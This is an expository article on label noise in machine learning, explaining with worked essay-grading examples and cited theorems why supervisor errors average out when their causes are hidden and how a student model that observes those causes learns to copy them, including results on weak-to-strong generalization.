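# Label noise that becomes learnable once the student observes its causes

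## What makes a wrong label noise to one learner and a pattern to another?

In supervised learning, a program learns to classify things from examples that already carry an answer, called the label. No source of labels is perfect. Annotators misread examples, rules of thumb fail in some cases, and models that label data for other models make mistakes. Researchers call these errors label noise. Enough data can drown out errors that have no pattern, but whether a learner can find a pattern in an error depends partly on what it can observe. A mistake that looks random to one learner can be predictable to another, and a learner that can predict a mistake will tend to reproduce it, because training measures success by agreement with the labels.

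Suppose a teacher marks essays pass or fail, and gets 5 percent of them wrong when rested but 60 percent wrong late at night. The teacher marks one essay in five late at night, and an essay's content doesn't affect when it is marked. (The numbers are invented, and the 60 percent is deliberately extreme.) Two models learn from the same essays and marks, one using only the text and the other using both the text and the time of marking.

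For the text-only model, every essay has a 16 percent chance of carrying a wrong mark, and nothing in the text shows which ones do, so its best policy is to predict the correct mark every time. The model with the timestamp can match the teacher more closely by predicting the correct mark for daytime timestamps and the opposite mark for nighttime ones.

The *supervisor* is the person, rule, or weaker model that produces the training labels, and the *student* is the model that learns from them. In research on weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger student learns from a weaker model and may end up more accurate than it. X is the student's ordinary input (here the text), Y is the true label, and Ỹ is the supervisor's label. A *cause of error*, Z, is a fact that makes supervisor errors more or less likely, beyond what X reveals. The *flip rate* is the probability that the supervisor's label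 is wrong given what the student sees. It is P(Ỹ ≠ Y | X) for the text-only student and P(Ỹ ≠ Y | X, Z) for the student that also sees the timestamp. Averaging the second student's flip rates of 5 and 60 percent over the hours of marking gives the text-only student's 16 percent.

The *best-fitting student* is the predictor with the lowest expected loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) on supervisor labels, given its inputs and unlimited data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) calls the equivalent object the pointwise Bayes predictor, and distinguishes it from the best predictor in a limited family of models and from the predictor learned from a finite training set. A real student may miss an error pattern that the best-fitting student would copy, because its model family is too limited or it has too little data.

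Real graders are much more accurate than the invented one. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) compared 644,670 scores from 1,329 raters of American school tests with scores that experts had fixed beforehand. The average gap was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2. Evening-shift raters were slightly less accurate than day-shift raters, though the study did not measure fatigue, and evening shifts were shorter. Individual raters also varied from day to day. Accuracy differed considerably between responses, and features of the text explained part of that difference, so a student that sees only the essays can still observe some of the causes of error.

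### The standard kinds of label noise

Researchers classify label noise by what the flip rate may depend on. The definitions below, for two possible labels, follow *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016).

| Kind of noise | Flip rate | What it assumes |
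|---|---|---|
| Uniform | One constant | Every example is equally likely to get a wrong label |
| Class-conditional | One constant for each true label | Good essays may fail more often than bad ones pass, but all good essays run the same risk |
| Instance-dependent, strict sense | Varies with the example, same for both true labels, always below one half | Some examples are harder than others, and the difficulty favours neither answer |
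| Instance- and label-dependent | Varies with the example and the true label | Only that an example's two flip rates add up to less than one |

Uniform and class-conditional noise are easy to analyse but implausible. Im and Grigas give the example of a blurred photograph, which is mislabelled more often than a sharp one. They also cite a 2021 statistical test that found evidence against the class-conditional assumption in real datasets. Menon and colleagues think it reasonable to expect human labellers to make more errors on intrinsically hard cases. In their main theorem, they prove that under strictly instance-dependent noise, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones.

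Which of these categories the noise falls into depends on the student's inputs as well as on the supervisor. For the student that sees only the text, the teacher's marks carry uniform noise at 16 percent, the most benign entry in the table. For the student that also sees the timestamp, an example is an essay together with an hour, so the noise in the same marks is instance-dependent. It also violates the condition that the flip rate stay below one half, because the rate at night is 60 percent.

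### "Irreducible" relative to what?

Statisticians often divide uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from chance in the process itself, and an epistemic part, which comes from the learner's ignorance. The usual test is whether more information would remove the uncertainty. One extra column in the data removes a good part of the uncertainty behind the teacher's 16 percent, but that uncertainty looks aleatoric to the text-only student because a million more essays would not reduce it.

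Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when described by a single feature but separate completely when a second is added. They conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not "absolute notions" but depend on the setting, including the choice of inputs. Adding a feature also makes the model harder to fit and increases the data it needs. The student with the timestamp needs enough examples of late-night marks to learn that they differ from the others.

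Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, goes further and treats reducibility as depending on both the uncertainty and the kind of data one proposes to collect. Here, recording the hour of each mark helps, but collecting more marked essays does not.

The word "irreducible" is ambiguous in a second way. A straight-line model of a curved relationship keeps making errors however much data it gets. Some researchers call these errors irreducible, as *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) points out, while others reserve the term for errors that no model could remove because X lacks the necessary features. The definition of the best-fitting student follows the stricter reading, so only missing inputs limit its performance.

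### Splitting up what the text leaves unexplained

Code a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The law of total variance, which separates the spread of a quantity into a part that some other variable explains and a part that it does not, can then be applied twice:

Var(Ỹ) = Var(E[Ỹ | X]) + E[Var(E[Ỹ | X, Z] | X)] + E[Var(Ỹ | X, Z)]

E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The first term, Var(E[Ỹ | X]), measures how much the expected mark differs from essay to essay, which is the variation that the text explains. The middle term measures how much the expected mark for a given essay changes with the hour, which is variation that Z explains but the text does not. The last term is the variation that remains when both the essay and the hour are known, such as the rested teacher's stray 5 percent. A student without Z cannot tell the last two terms apart, so their entire sum, E[Var(Ỹ | X)], looks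 like noise.

Suppose that half the essays deserve to pass and that the text determines which ones. The total variance of the marks is then 0.25. The text explains 0.116 of it, the hour of marking explains 0.048, and neither explains the remaining 0.086. The hour therefore accounts for 36 percent of the variance that a student who sees only the text has to treat as noise.

If there are several causes, the last term splits again for each one. Cell biologists use the same method. *The circadian oscillator analysed at the single‐transcript level* conditions on one variable after another to separate variation due to time of day or cell size from the variation that would remain among cells in identical conditions.

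Variance needs numbers, whereas entropy, the average surprise of an outcome in bits, works for labels of any type. The matching statement is

H(Ỹ | X, Z) ≤ H(Ỹ | X)

The left side is the uncertainty about the supervisor's label that remains once the student knows X and Z, and the right side is what remains when the student knows only X. Their difference, the conditional mutual information, is zero only when Z doesn't help predict the supervisor's label beyond what X already provides. In the essay example, observing Z in addition to X reduces the uncertainty from 0.63 bits to 0.42.

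E[Var(Ỹ | X)] is the lowest expected squared error that any student with inputs X can reach, and H(Ỹ | X) is the lowest expected log loss, the penalty most classifiers are trained to minimize. The inequality therefore guarantees that giving a student additional inputs never worsens its best possible fit to the supervisor's labels.

That guarantee holds on average but can fail for particular groups. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the uncertainty of classifiers, makes this point about added features in general. Here, knowing the hour lowers the student's uncertainty about daytime marks from 0.63 bits to 0.29 but raises its uncertainty about night marks to 0.97. It still matches more of the night marks than the text-only student did (60 percent against 40), because the text-only student confidently predicted marks that a tired teacher usually did not give.

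Neither formula includes the true label Y. Both describe how well a student can predict the supervisor, and a student that does this better may or may not predict Y more accurately.

### Seeing a cause, computing its effect, being rewarded for using it

Saying that a student "knows why" its supervisor errs conflates three conditions that can hold separately.

A student sees a cause when its inputs include Z or something that stands in for Z. The stand-in can be as innocuous as a surname. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied marks at a large American public university that uses the Canvas course software. Work that graders reached later got lower scores, harsher comments and more complaints. Georgetown University's *unintended consequences of order of grading*, a blog post about the study, puts the difference at 3 to 4 points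 out of 100. If the grading order is unrelated to who wrote the work, the researchers note, the harm to any one person is "akin to a random occurrence". Canvas, however, sorts submissions by surname. The average position in the queue was 8 for names beginning with A and 40 for names beginning with Z, so the bias disadvantaged people late in the alphabet. It reversed when graders worked from Z to A.

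A student model that learned from such marks and saw surnames would have a partial view of the grader's decline without any timestamp at all. Shuffling the submissions, the remedy that Pei and colleagues recommend, would take that view away while leaving the graders exactly as tired. (Lower scores do not by themselves prove worse grading, since late graders might simply catch more mistakes. The complaints are the evidence against that reading, and they are indirect.)

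A cause among the inputs helps a student only if the student can work out what follows from it. If the timestamp column were encrypted, it would be just as informative under Shannon's theory of information, which sets no limit on computation, but useless in practice to a student that cannot break the code. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses intercepted messages to make this argument and defines a measure based on it. The measure, conditional V-entropy, is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in a chosen family V can reach. If V contains every possible predictor, it equals ordinary conditional entropy. Enlarging V never raises it, and neither does adding inputs, provided that the predictors can ignore them.

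A student can come to predict its supervisor's errors either because someone adds a column to its data or because it becomes capable enough to use a column that was already there. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the limiting case of a strong pseudorandom generator, whose output follows a fixed rule but looks random to any observer with realistic computing power and no access to the secret seed. For the cases in between, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of Xu and colleagues' measure, which is the relevant one for a student with limits. It measures how much an added variable Z tells a given family of models beyond what a known variable X already supplies.

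What the student learns also depends on what training rewards. Xu and colleagues recall that entropy can be interpreted as a betting game in which a player earns something for each correct guess. In training, the labels used in the loss determine which guesses are correct. If those are the true labels Y, knowing the hour of marking Z doesn't help the student, because the hour has no bearing on how good an essay is: H(Y | X, Z) = H(Y | X). If they are the teacher's marks Ỹ, knowing the hour helps. Even if a student can see the clock and compute how the teacher errs at night, training gives it no reason to use this information unless the loss refers to Ỹ.

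All three conditions hold in the essay example, and the outcome is bad. The text-only student agrees with 84 percent of the teacher's marks and judges every essay correctly. Adding the timestamp raises agreement to 88 percent but makes the student misjudge one essay in five. This result depends on how often the tired teacher errs. If the rate had been 30 percent instead of 60, the timestamp would still have improved the student's predicted probabilities, and its pass-or-fail answers would all have stayed correct. More knowledge of what makes a supervisor err never worsens the best attainable fit to that supervisor, but it sometimes worsens the fit to the truth.

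## Why do supervisor errors average out when their causes are hidden?

Suppose a student marks a new essay by taking a majority vote of the marks on the most similar essays in its training data, and that essays this similar all deserve the same mark. At the teacher's flip rate of 16 percent, a student that consults one similar essay is wrong 16 percent of the time. With five, it is wrong about 3 percent of the time, and with twenty-five, about once in 30,000. The individual marks are no more accurate, but nothing in the text makes the wrong ones cluster, so correct marks outnumber them almost everywhere.

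Menon and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem does not depend on voting or on every example's answer being certain, and it allows the flip rate to differ between examples.

### The derivation

η(x) is the probability that the correct answer for an example x is positive (here, a pass). It is 1 or 0 when x determines the answer and between 0 and 1 otherwise. Menon and colleagues write the two classes as 1 and −1, so ρ₁(x) is the probability that a truly positive example is labeled negative, and ρ₋₁(x) is the probability that a truly negative example is labeled positive.

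A positive supervisor label can come about in two ways. Either the true label is positive and the supervisor keeps it, or the true label is negative and the supervisor flips it. Adding the two probabilities gives the chance that the supervisor's label is positive:

η̄(x) = (1 − ρ₁(x)) η(x) + ρ₋₁(x) (1 − η(x))

Now let both flip rates equal f(x), which is the strict sense of instance-dependent noise. The formula becomes η̄ = f + (1 − 2f)η, and subtracting one half from both sides gives

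η̄(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) (η(x) − ½)

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the best classifier under it answers "positive" whenever the probability of a positive exceeds one half. If f(x) is below one half, then 1 − 2f(x) is positive, and η̄ lies on the same side of one half as η. The best classifier for the supervisor's labels is therefore also the best classifier for the true labels. For a good essay, η is 1 and η̄ is 0.84, and for a bad one, η is 0 and η̄ is 0.16.

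A hidden cause enters this argument only through an average. For the text-only student, f(x) is the 16 percent average over the hours of marking. Individual hours can be as bad as one likes. If the teacher got every late-night essay wrong, the average would rise only to 24 percent, and the best text-only student would still judge every essay correctly. (A student that sees the hour loses this protection.)

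The average flip rate also has to be the same for both true labels. Suppose the teacher left the weakest essays until last and the text did not fully reveal which ones were weak. Bad essays would have a higher flip rate than good ones with the same text, and the last step of the derivation would fail.

### From the best student to a nearly best one

No real student reaches the optimum, so it matters how much a shortfall in agreement with the supervisor costs in accuracy. The standard measure is regret, the gap between a classifier's error rate and the lowest achievable one. If a classifier gives the wrong side's answer at x, it adds |2η(x) − 1| to its regret on true labels. On supervisor labels it adds |2η̄(x) − 1|, which by the equation above is (1 − 2f(x)) times as much. Let ρmax be the highest flip rate for any input. Then

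regret on true labels ≤ regret on supervisor labels ÷ (1 − 2ρmax)

For the text-only student, the divisor is 0.68. If the student agrees with 82 percent of the teacher's marks, two points below the best possible 84, its accuracy is at most about three points below the best possible. The bound depends on the input with the highest flip rate, however rare that input is. If a single kind of essay had a flip rate of 45 percent, the divisor would be 0.1, and the same two-point gap in agreement could mean a loss of twenty points in accuracy.

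### Why one half is special

The 0-1 loss treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly, and many real decisions don't. Suppose "positive" now means that an essay is plagiarised and a school wants to investigate whenever the chance exceeds 20 percent. Putting a general threshold t in place of η shows where it ends up on the supervisor's scale:

t + f(x)(1 − 2t)

The flip rate drops out only when t is one half. If f is the same for every essay, the school can correct for it by moving the cutoff. At a flip rate of 16 percent, the new cutoff is about 30 percent. If f varies, no single cutoff works. An essay with a 10 percent chance of plagiarism and a flip rate of 30 percent gets a positive label 34 percent of the time. One with a 30 percent chance and a flip rate of 2 percent gets a positive label only 31 percent of the time, although it is the one the school should investigate. Menon and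 colleagues prove that, in general, one half is the only threshold that still works under instance-dependent noise.

The same pair of essays shows that such noise can scramble a ranking. Menon and colleagues construct another case, in which the flip rate for each example is half of η, the probability that the example is positive. The probability of a positive label after flipping is then η(3/2 − η). An example that is 75 percent likely to be positive gets a positive label 56 percent of the time, while one that is 95 percent likely gets one only 52 percent of the time. Both rates are above one half, so both examples are still correctly classified as positive, but they are ranked in the wrong order.

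Anyone who needs a different threshold or reliable probabilities has to learn the flip rates. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) analyses a method that learns them from a small set of examples with audited labels. If the flip rate depends only on the class, the error that comes from the audited set shrinks quickly as the set grows. If it depends on the instance, the audited set becomes the main limit on accuracy and has to be much larger.

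### The price in data

Averaging has a cost even where it works. In the central equation the distance from one half, which is what the student has to detect, shrinks by the factor 1 − 2f. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the matching statement for whole classifiers under uniform noise. A classifier with true error rate R disagrees with the supervisor at the rate

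f + (1 − 2f)R

With clean labels, a perfect classifier and one that errs 5 percent of the time differ by 5 points in measured error. At a flip rate of 22 percent, they disagree with the supervisor 22 and 24.8 percent of the time, so the gap is only 2.8 points. Random fluctuation in a measured rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap 0.56 times as wide takes 1/0.56², or about 3.2 times, as many labels.

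A theorem of Angluin and Laird from 1988, which Diochnos proves in a modern form, makes this precise. Suppose the student picks, from a finite family of H classifiers that includes a perfect one, whichever disagrees least with the supervisor. To get a true error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) ÷ (ε²(1 − 2f)²)

labels. The perfect classifier disagrees with the supervisor at rate f, and every classifier that is too inaccurate disagrees at a rate of at least f + ε(1 − 2f). If the sample measures each classifier's disagreement to within half of that gap, no bad classifier can beat the perfect one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, bounds the chance that any one measurement is off by more, and adding those chances over all H classifiers gives the formula. For a million classifiers, a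 target error of 5 percent and a failure probability of 1 percent, the formula asks for about 15,300 labels at f = 0 and 48,800 at f = 0.22.

| Flip rate f | Signal that remains, 1 − 2f | Labels required, as a multiple of the formula's value at f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 16% | 0.68 | 2.2 |
| 22% | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 100 |

These multiples show roughly how the number of labels needed grows with noise. With perfectly clean labels, a student can discard any classifier after a single mistake, so it needs fewer labels than the formula suggests. But the squared factor is unavoidable. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that under uniform noise the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2f)², even for a learner that receives its examples as quantum states. Such a learner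 could measure those states to get ordinary examples, so the limit applies to ordinary students too.

An average flip rate can understate how much training data the student needs. Suppose a supervisor errs on 2 percent of easy examples and 42 percent of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, for an average of 22 percent. If the student has to learn the two kinds separately, it needs about 1.1 times as many examples as it would with clean labels for the easy kind, and about 39 times as many for the hard kind. A training set that is large enough overall can therefore still have too few hard examples for the student to do better than guess on them.

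### Hidden errors that do not cancel

Keeping the cause out of the student's sight does not guarantee any of this. Consider a reviewer who labels programs as vulnerable or safe, misses 60 percent of the vulnerable ones, and never raises a false alarm. Assume that the misses are random as far as the student can tell. Then ρ₁ is 0.6, ρ₋₁ is 0, and the corrupted probability is

η̄(x) = 0.4 η(x)

Even a program that is certain to be vulnerable gets a positive label only 40 percent of the time, so the best-fitting student, if it must answer yes or no, calls every program safe. More labels of the same kind would not change its answer. If one program in ten is vulnerable, this student agrees with 96 percent of the reviewer's labels and classifies 90 percent of programs correctly. The reviewer classified 94 percent correctly and caught 40 percent of the vulnerabilities, while the student catches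 none.

The student's probabilities are still useful because 0.4η rises whenever η does, which preserves the ranking of programs. Menon and colleagues show that this holds for class-conditional noise generally, provided that the two flip rates sum to less than one. They also give the cutoff that restores the right answers, (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₋₁)/2, which is 0.2 here. Someone who knew the reviewer's miss rate could therefore recover the best classifier from the student's probabilities, but not from a list of "safe" verdicts.

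This kind of noise is common in practice. In positive-unlabelled learning, researchers have confirmed examples of one class and many unlabelled examples, and treating all the unlabelled ones as negative mislabels the positives among them. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* mentions this case and points out that the ordinary nearest-neighbour vote is no longer consistent under class-dependent noise, meaning that it need not approach the best classifier as the data grow.

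An expression in *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) separates the two effects at work. Rearranged, it is

η̄ − ½ = (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₋₁)(η − ½) + (ρ₋₁ − ρ₁)/2

The first term shrinks the signal, as before. The second shifts it towards one answer and disappears when the two flip rates are equal. For the reviewer, the shift is −0.3 and the first term never exceeds 0.2, so the sum is always negative. A shift that favours the more likely answer can instead make the signal stronger than in clean labels. For example, if a positive is 60 percent likely, and the supervisor flips 5 percent of positives and 25 percent of negatives, the label is positive 67 percent of the time. The 2018 paper proves that noise of this sort can improve a classifier trained on it.

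Whether a shift matters depends on how the student uses the supervisor. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker rewards a model's answers. It finds that training favours good answers over bad ones depending on Youden's index, which is 1 minus the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers and minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A checker that rejected 60 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones would still give correct answers an average reward of 0.4 and wrong answers none. Such error rates would only slow this model's learning, though they would ruin a student trained to copy labels.

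A flip rate above one half is worse because it reverses the signal instead of shrinking or shifting it. Suppose one essay in ten is satirical, and the teacher tends to take satire literally. Averaged over the hours of marking, the teacher misjudges 70 percent of satirical essays and 10 percent of the others. The overall error rate is 16 percent, the same as in the original example. But the best text-only student now misjudges every satirical essay, while the teacher judges 30 percent of them correctly. The student is still more accurate overall, at 90 percent against the teacher's 84.

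The overall rate does not distinguish the two teachers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a similar problem with test suites that reward some incorrect programs. Youden's index was positive, and the share of wrong answers did not grow, as the theory predicts. It drifted down in one family of runs and stayed flat in the other two. Yet close to half of the undeserved reward in a run went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that were predictable in advance. Im and Grigas prove that, without some assumption that rules out such concentrated errors, no method that uses only noisy labels can guarantee an error below a constant proportional to the average noise rate.

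### What real training lacks

The theorem compares the best classifiers of any kind, but real students choose from a limited family, and that can be enough to break the result. Suppose a student has only two rules available. Rule A misjudges poems, which make up 10 percent of the work, and rule B misjudges lab reports, which make up 15 percent, so rule A is better. But the teacher's flip rate is 5 percent on poems and 40 percent on lab reports, so rule A loses 9 points of agreement with the teacher (10 × 0.9) and rule B loses only 3 (15 × 0.2). Training therefore selects rule B, because mistakes count for less on work the supervisor finds hard to judge. A student with a richer family would avoid the problem by finding a rule that handles both kinds of work. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee can fail for restricted families. Under uniform noise it holds even for those families,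 because disagreement with the teacher, f + (1 − 2f)R, ranks all classifiers in the same order as their true error R.

The choice of loss is another weak point. Diochnos shows that minimizing disagreements directly is computationally hard even for some very simple rules, those that require every feature on a list to be present. Practitioners therefore minimize a smooth substitute such as log loss. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) calls a loss noise-tolerant if the predictor that minimizes it on noisy labels also minimizes it on clean ones. Log loss does not meet this standard, since its minimizer on noisy labels is η̄ rather than η. With an unlimited model family, this is harmless for yes-or-no answers because η̄ is on the correct side of one half.

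Label noise can do severe damage when the student is limited to a narrow family of predictors. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) recounts a result about linear predictors that Long and Servedio published in 2010. For any loss in a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss, and any uniform flip rate between zero and one half, they constructed a problem on which minimizing the loss yields no useful accuracy. The student could still find the right classifier from the same labels if it could instead minimize the number of labels it disagrees with.

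Finally, the derivation assumes unlimited data, but a large neural network can fit every label in a finite training set, including the wrong ones. It then behaves less like the student that polls twenty-five neighbours and more like the one that copies a single neighbour, whose error rate stays at 16 percent however many essays it trains on. Networks usually fall between these two cases. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites experiments in which networks that fit noisy labels exactly showed "tempered overfitting", meaning their error settled above the best achievable level. The paper's own guarantee for regression with corrupted labels also has an error floor, which rises with the share of corrupt labels.

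## What does the best-fitting student learn once it sees the cause?

Suppose the school prints its marking form in two versions. On one form in five, the pass and fail boxes have swapped places, and the teacher, who ticks from habit, enters the wrong mark 90 percent of the time. On the usual form the teacher errs 5 percent of the time. Half the essays deserve to pass, the text settles which ones, and the school hands out the forms at random. X is still the text, but Z now stands for the form, with Z = 1 for the swapped version. (An error rate as high as 90 percent needs some mechanism like this, since a teacher who merely guessed would be right half the time.)

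The teacher marks 1,000 essays, 800 of which come with the usual form. It gives 760 of those the correct mark and 40 the wrong one. Of the other 200, it gives 20 the correct mark and 180 the wrong one, so the overall flip rate is 22 percent. As before, the text-only student does best by always giving the correct mark. It is then 100 percent accurate and agrees with the teacher on 78 percent of the essays.

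A student that also sees the form increases its agreement by reversing its answer whenever the form is the swapped one. It gains agreement on 180 essays and loses it on 20, which raises the total to 94 percent. Its accuracy falls to 80 percent, even though it has the same text.

This student is slightly more accurate than the teacher, whose accuracy is 78 percent. It has learned the teacher's tendency, so it is right about the 40 essays that the teacher marked incorrectly with the usual form, and wrong about 20 essays that the teacher marked correctly despite the swapped form.

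Training strongly favours the student that sees the form, although it is less accurate. The text-only student always gives the correct mark a probability of 78 percent, and its log loss on the teacher's marks is 0.76 bits. The student that sees the form gives the correct mark a probability of 95 percent on usual forms and 10 percent on swapped ones, and its log loss is 0.32 bits. Testing both students on new marks from the same teacher would give the same ranking.

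A text paired with a swapped form has a flip rate of 90 percent, so Menon and colleagues' theorem does not cover this student. But the student has not lost any information about the essays. Solving their formula for the supervisor's labels for the true probability gives

η = (η̄ − ρ₋₁) ÷ (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₋₁)

Someone who knew what the swapped form does to the marks could turn the student's answers back into correct ones. For a good essay on a swapped form, the calculation is (0.1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 1.8), which is 1. It fails only if the two flip rates add up to exactly one, in which case the marks carry no information about the essay.

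### A partial view of the cause

Students often see only a stand-in for the cause. Suppose this one sees a batch code, W, that matches Z with probability a, whichever form the teacher used. At a = 0.5 the code is useless, and at a = 1 it is as good as seeing the form. When W = 1, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a swapped form:

P(Z = 1 | W = 1) = 0.2a ÷ (0.2a + 0.8(1 − a))

The flip rate is 0.05 plus 0.85 times the chance of a swapped form, so it reaches one half when that chance is 0.45/0.85, or about 53 percent, which is odds of 9 to 8. Before the student sees the code, the odds of a swapped form are 1 to 4, and a code of 1 multiplies them by a/(1 − a). The student's answers therefore flip when a/(1 − a) = 4.5, or a = 9/11, about 0.82. Its answers on essays with W = 0 never flip, because the flip rate for those essays only falls as the code improves.

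| Reliability of the code, a | Flip rate when W = 1 | Agreement with the teacher | Accuracy | Log loss on the teacher's marks (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 22% | 78% | 100% | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 36% | 78% | 100% | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 47.5% | 78% | 100% | 0.64 |
| 0.85 | 55% | 81% | 71% | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 64% | 85% | 74% | 0.52 |
| 1.00 | 90% | 94% | 80% | 0.32 |

At the threshold, a tiny improvement in the code can lower accuracy from 100 percent to 69 percent while barely increasing agreement with the teacher. Just past the threshold, W = 1 on 31 percent of essays, and the student reverses its answer on all of them. On most of these essays, the teacher is about as likely to be wrong as right. Agreement barely changes because at a flip rate of one half, both answers match the teacher equally often.

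Accuracy then recovers as the code gets better, because the student wrongly reverses fewer essays that came with the usual form. It doesn't get back to the teacher's 78 percent until a is about 0.97. When a is between 0.82 and 0.97, the student is less accurate than both its teacher and a student that sees the form perfectly.

The student's stated probabilities change gradually. On essays with W = 1, the probability it assigns to the correct mark falls from 78 percent to 64, 52.5, 45 and finally 10. The student becomes less confident in answers that are still right well before any answer changes.

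The reliability the code needs before any answer flips depends on how common the swapped kind of form is and how high its error rate is. If only one form in twenty is the swapped kind, the code must be about 96 percent reliable. If one form in five is the swapped kind but its error rate is 60 percent, the code must be about 95 percent reliable. If the cause never pushes the error rate above one half, the student's probabilities are distorted but no answer flips.

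### The same trade under squared loss

That damage is easier to follow with a measure that has no threshold. With a pass coded as 1 and a fail as 0, we can use the squared distance between the student's predicted probability of a pass and the true label. In this example, the distance before squaring is the flip rate given what the student sees. The average squared distance is 0.22², or 0.048, for the text-only student and 0.164 for the student that sees the form. It is 0.079 with a code that is 80 percent reliable and 0.092 with one that is 85 percent reliable.

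Li and Cai (2026) derive a general formula for such cases in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. The truth f, the supervisor g and the supervisor's error e are all functions of the input, with g = f + e. For any function h, ‖h‖² is the average of h squared over all inputs, so ‖e‖² is the supervisor's mean squared error, or risk.

The student can represent a certain set of functions, such as all weighted sums of a fixed list of features. With unlimited data, least-squares training picks the function in this set that lies closest to the supervisor's labels. Geometrically, that is a perpendicular projection, which the formula writes as P. Projecting a sum gives the sum of the projections, so the student learns Pg = Pf + Pe. Its error is

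Pg − f = Pe − (f − Pf)

The first piece lies inside the set that the student can represent and the second is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, their squares add:

student's risk = ‖f − Pf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

The first term is the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. The second is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent, and the student learns all of it. The supervisor's own risk is ‖Pe‖² + ‖e − Pe‖². Training on the supervisor's labels therefore removes the error that the student cannot represent, but also loses any part of the truth that it cannot represent. The student has lower risk than its supervisor only if the removed error is larger than this loss.

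In the essay example, the text determines the true label, so the first term is zero. A student that sees only the text can represent only the average effect of the forms, which is a 22 percent flip rate for every essay. A student that sees the form can also represent how the effect differs between forms.

An example with three features illustrates both terms. Let u, v and z be independent, each with mean zero and variance one. The truth is u + 0.5v. The supervisor's labels are u + z, so they omit v and include z, which is unrelated to the truth. The supervisor's error is z − 0.5v, so its risk is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

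| Features the student can use | What it learns | Truth it cannot represent | Supervisor error it can represent | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | u | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| u, v | u | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| u, v, z | u + z | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Giving the student v does not change the function it learns, because the labels do not vary with v and the best weight to put on it is zero. The student used to ignore v because it could not observe it, and now does so because it is imitating a supervisor that ignores v. The same student trained on true labels would have had no error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), an analysis of knowledge transfer in high-dimensional linear regression, finds the same kind of limit, in which a gap in what the teacher can represent leads the student to discard information that it could have learned.

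Giving the student z is harmful because z explains everything in the labels that u doesn't. The student can then fit the supervisor exactly, and it fully copies the supervisor's irrelevant response to z. A noisy version of z whose correlation with z is r would raise the risk to 0.25 + r². The risk therefore increases gradually with r, reaching 0.5 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.06 at 0.9.

### Better fit, paid for in error

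An earlier result explains why the damage is so predictable. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that the student's risk is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the mean squared gap between the trained student and the supervisor's labels. The theorem assumes squared loss, a student that finds the best fit, and a convex student class that contains the truth. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.

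The proof is geometric. The student's function is the point in its class closest to the supervisor. Because the class is convex and contains the truth, moving the student's function a small step straight towards the truth keeps it in the class, so the step can't bring it closer to the supervisor. The angle at the student's function between the directions to the truth and to the supervisor is therefore at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. These squared distances are the risks and the misfit, so the supervisor's risk is at least the student's risk plus the misfit.

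If the class consists of all weighted sums of some features, the student could also step directly away from the truth, so the angle is exactly right. As Li and Cai point out, their formula then gives Charikar and colleagues' result as an equality:

supervisor's risk = student's risk + misfit

The left side, the teacher's risk, does not depend on the student. Once a student of this kind can represent the truth, any new input that improves its fit to the teacher therefore raises its true error by the same amount. In the essay example, a wrong mark has a squared error of 1, so the teacher's risk is 0.22. The text-only student has a true error of 0.048 and a misfit of 0.172, while the student that sees the form has a true error of 0.164 and a misfit of 0.056. In the three-feature example, the teacher's risk is 1.25. The second student has a true error of 0.25 and a misfit of 1, and the third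 has a true error of 1.25 and no misfit.

This guarantee does not extend to accuracy. With the 85 percent reliable batch code, the student's squared error is 0.092, less than half the teacher's, but it classifies only 71 percent of essays correctly, compared with the teacher's 78 percent. Many of the student's probabilities are slightly on the wrong side of one half. Squared loss penalizes these only slightly, while accuracy counts each as a full mistake.

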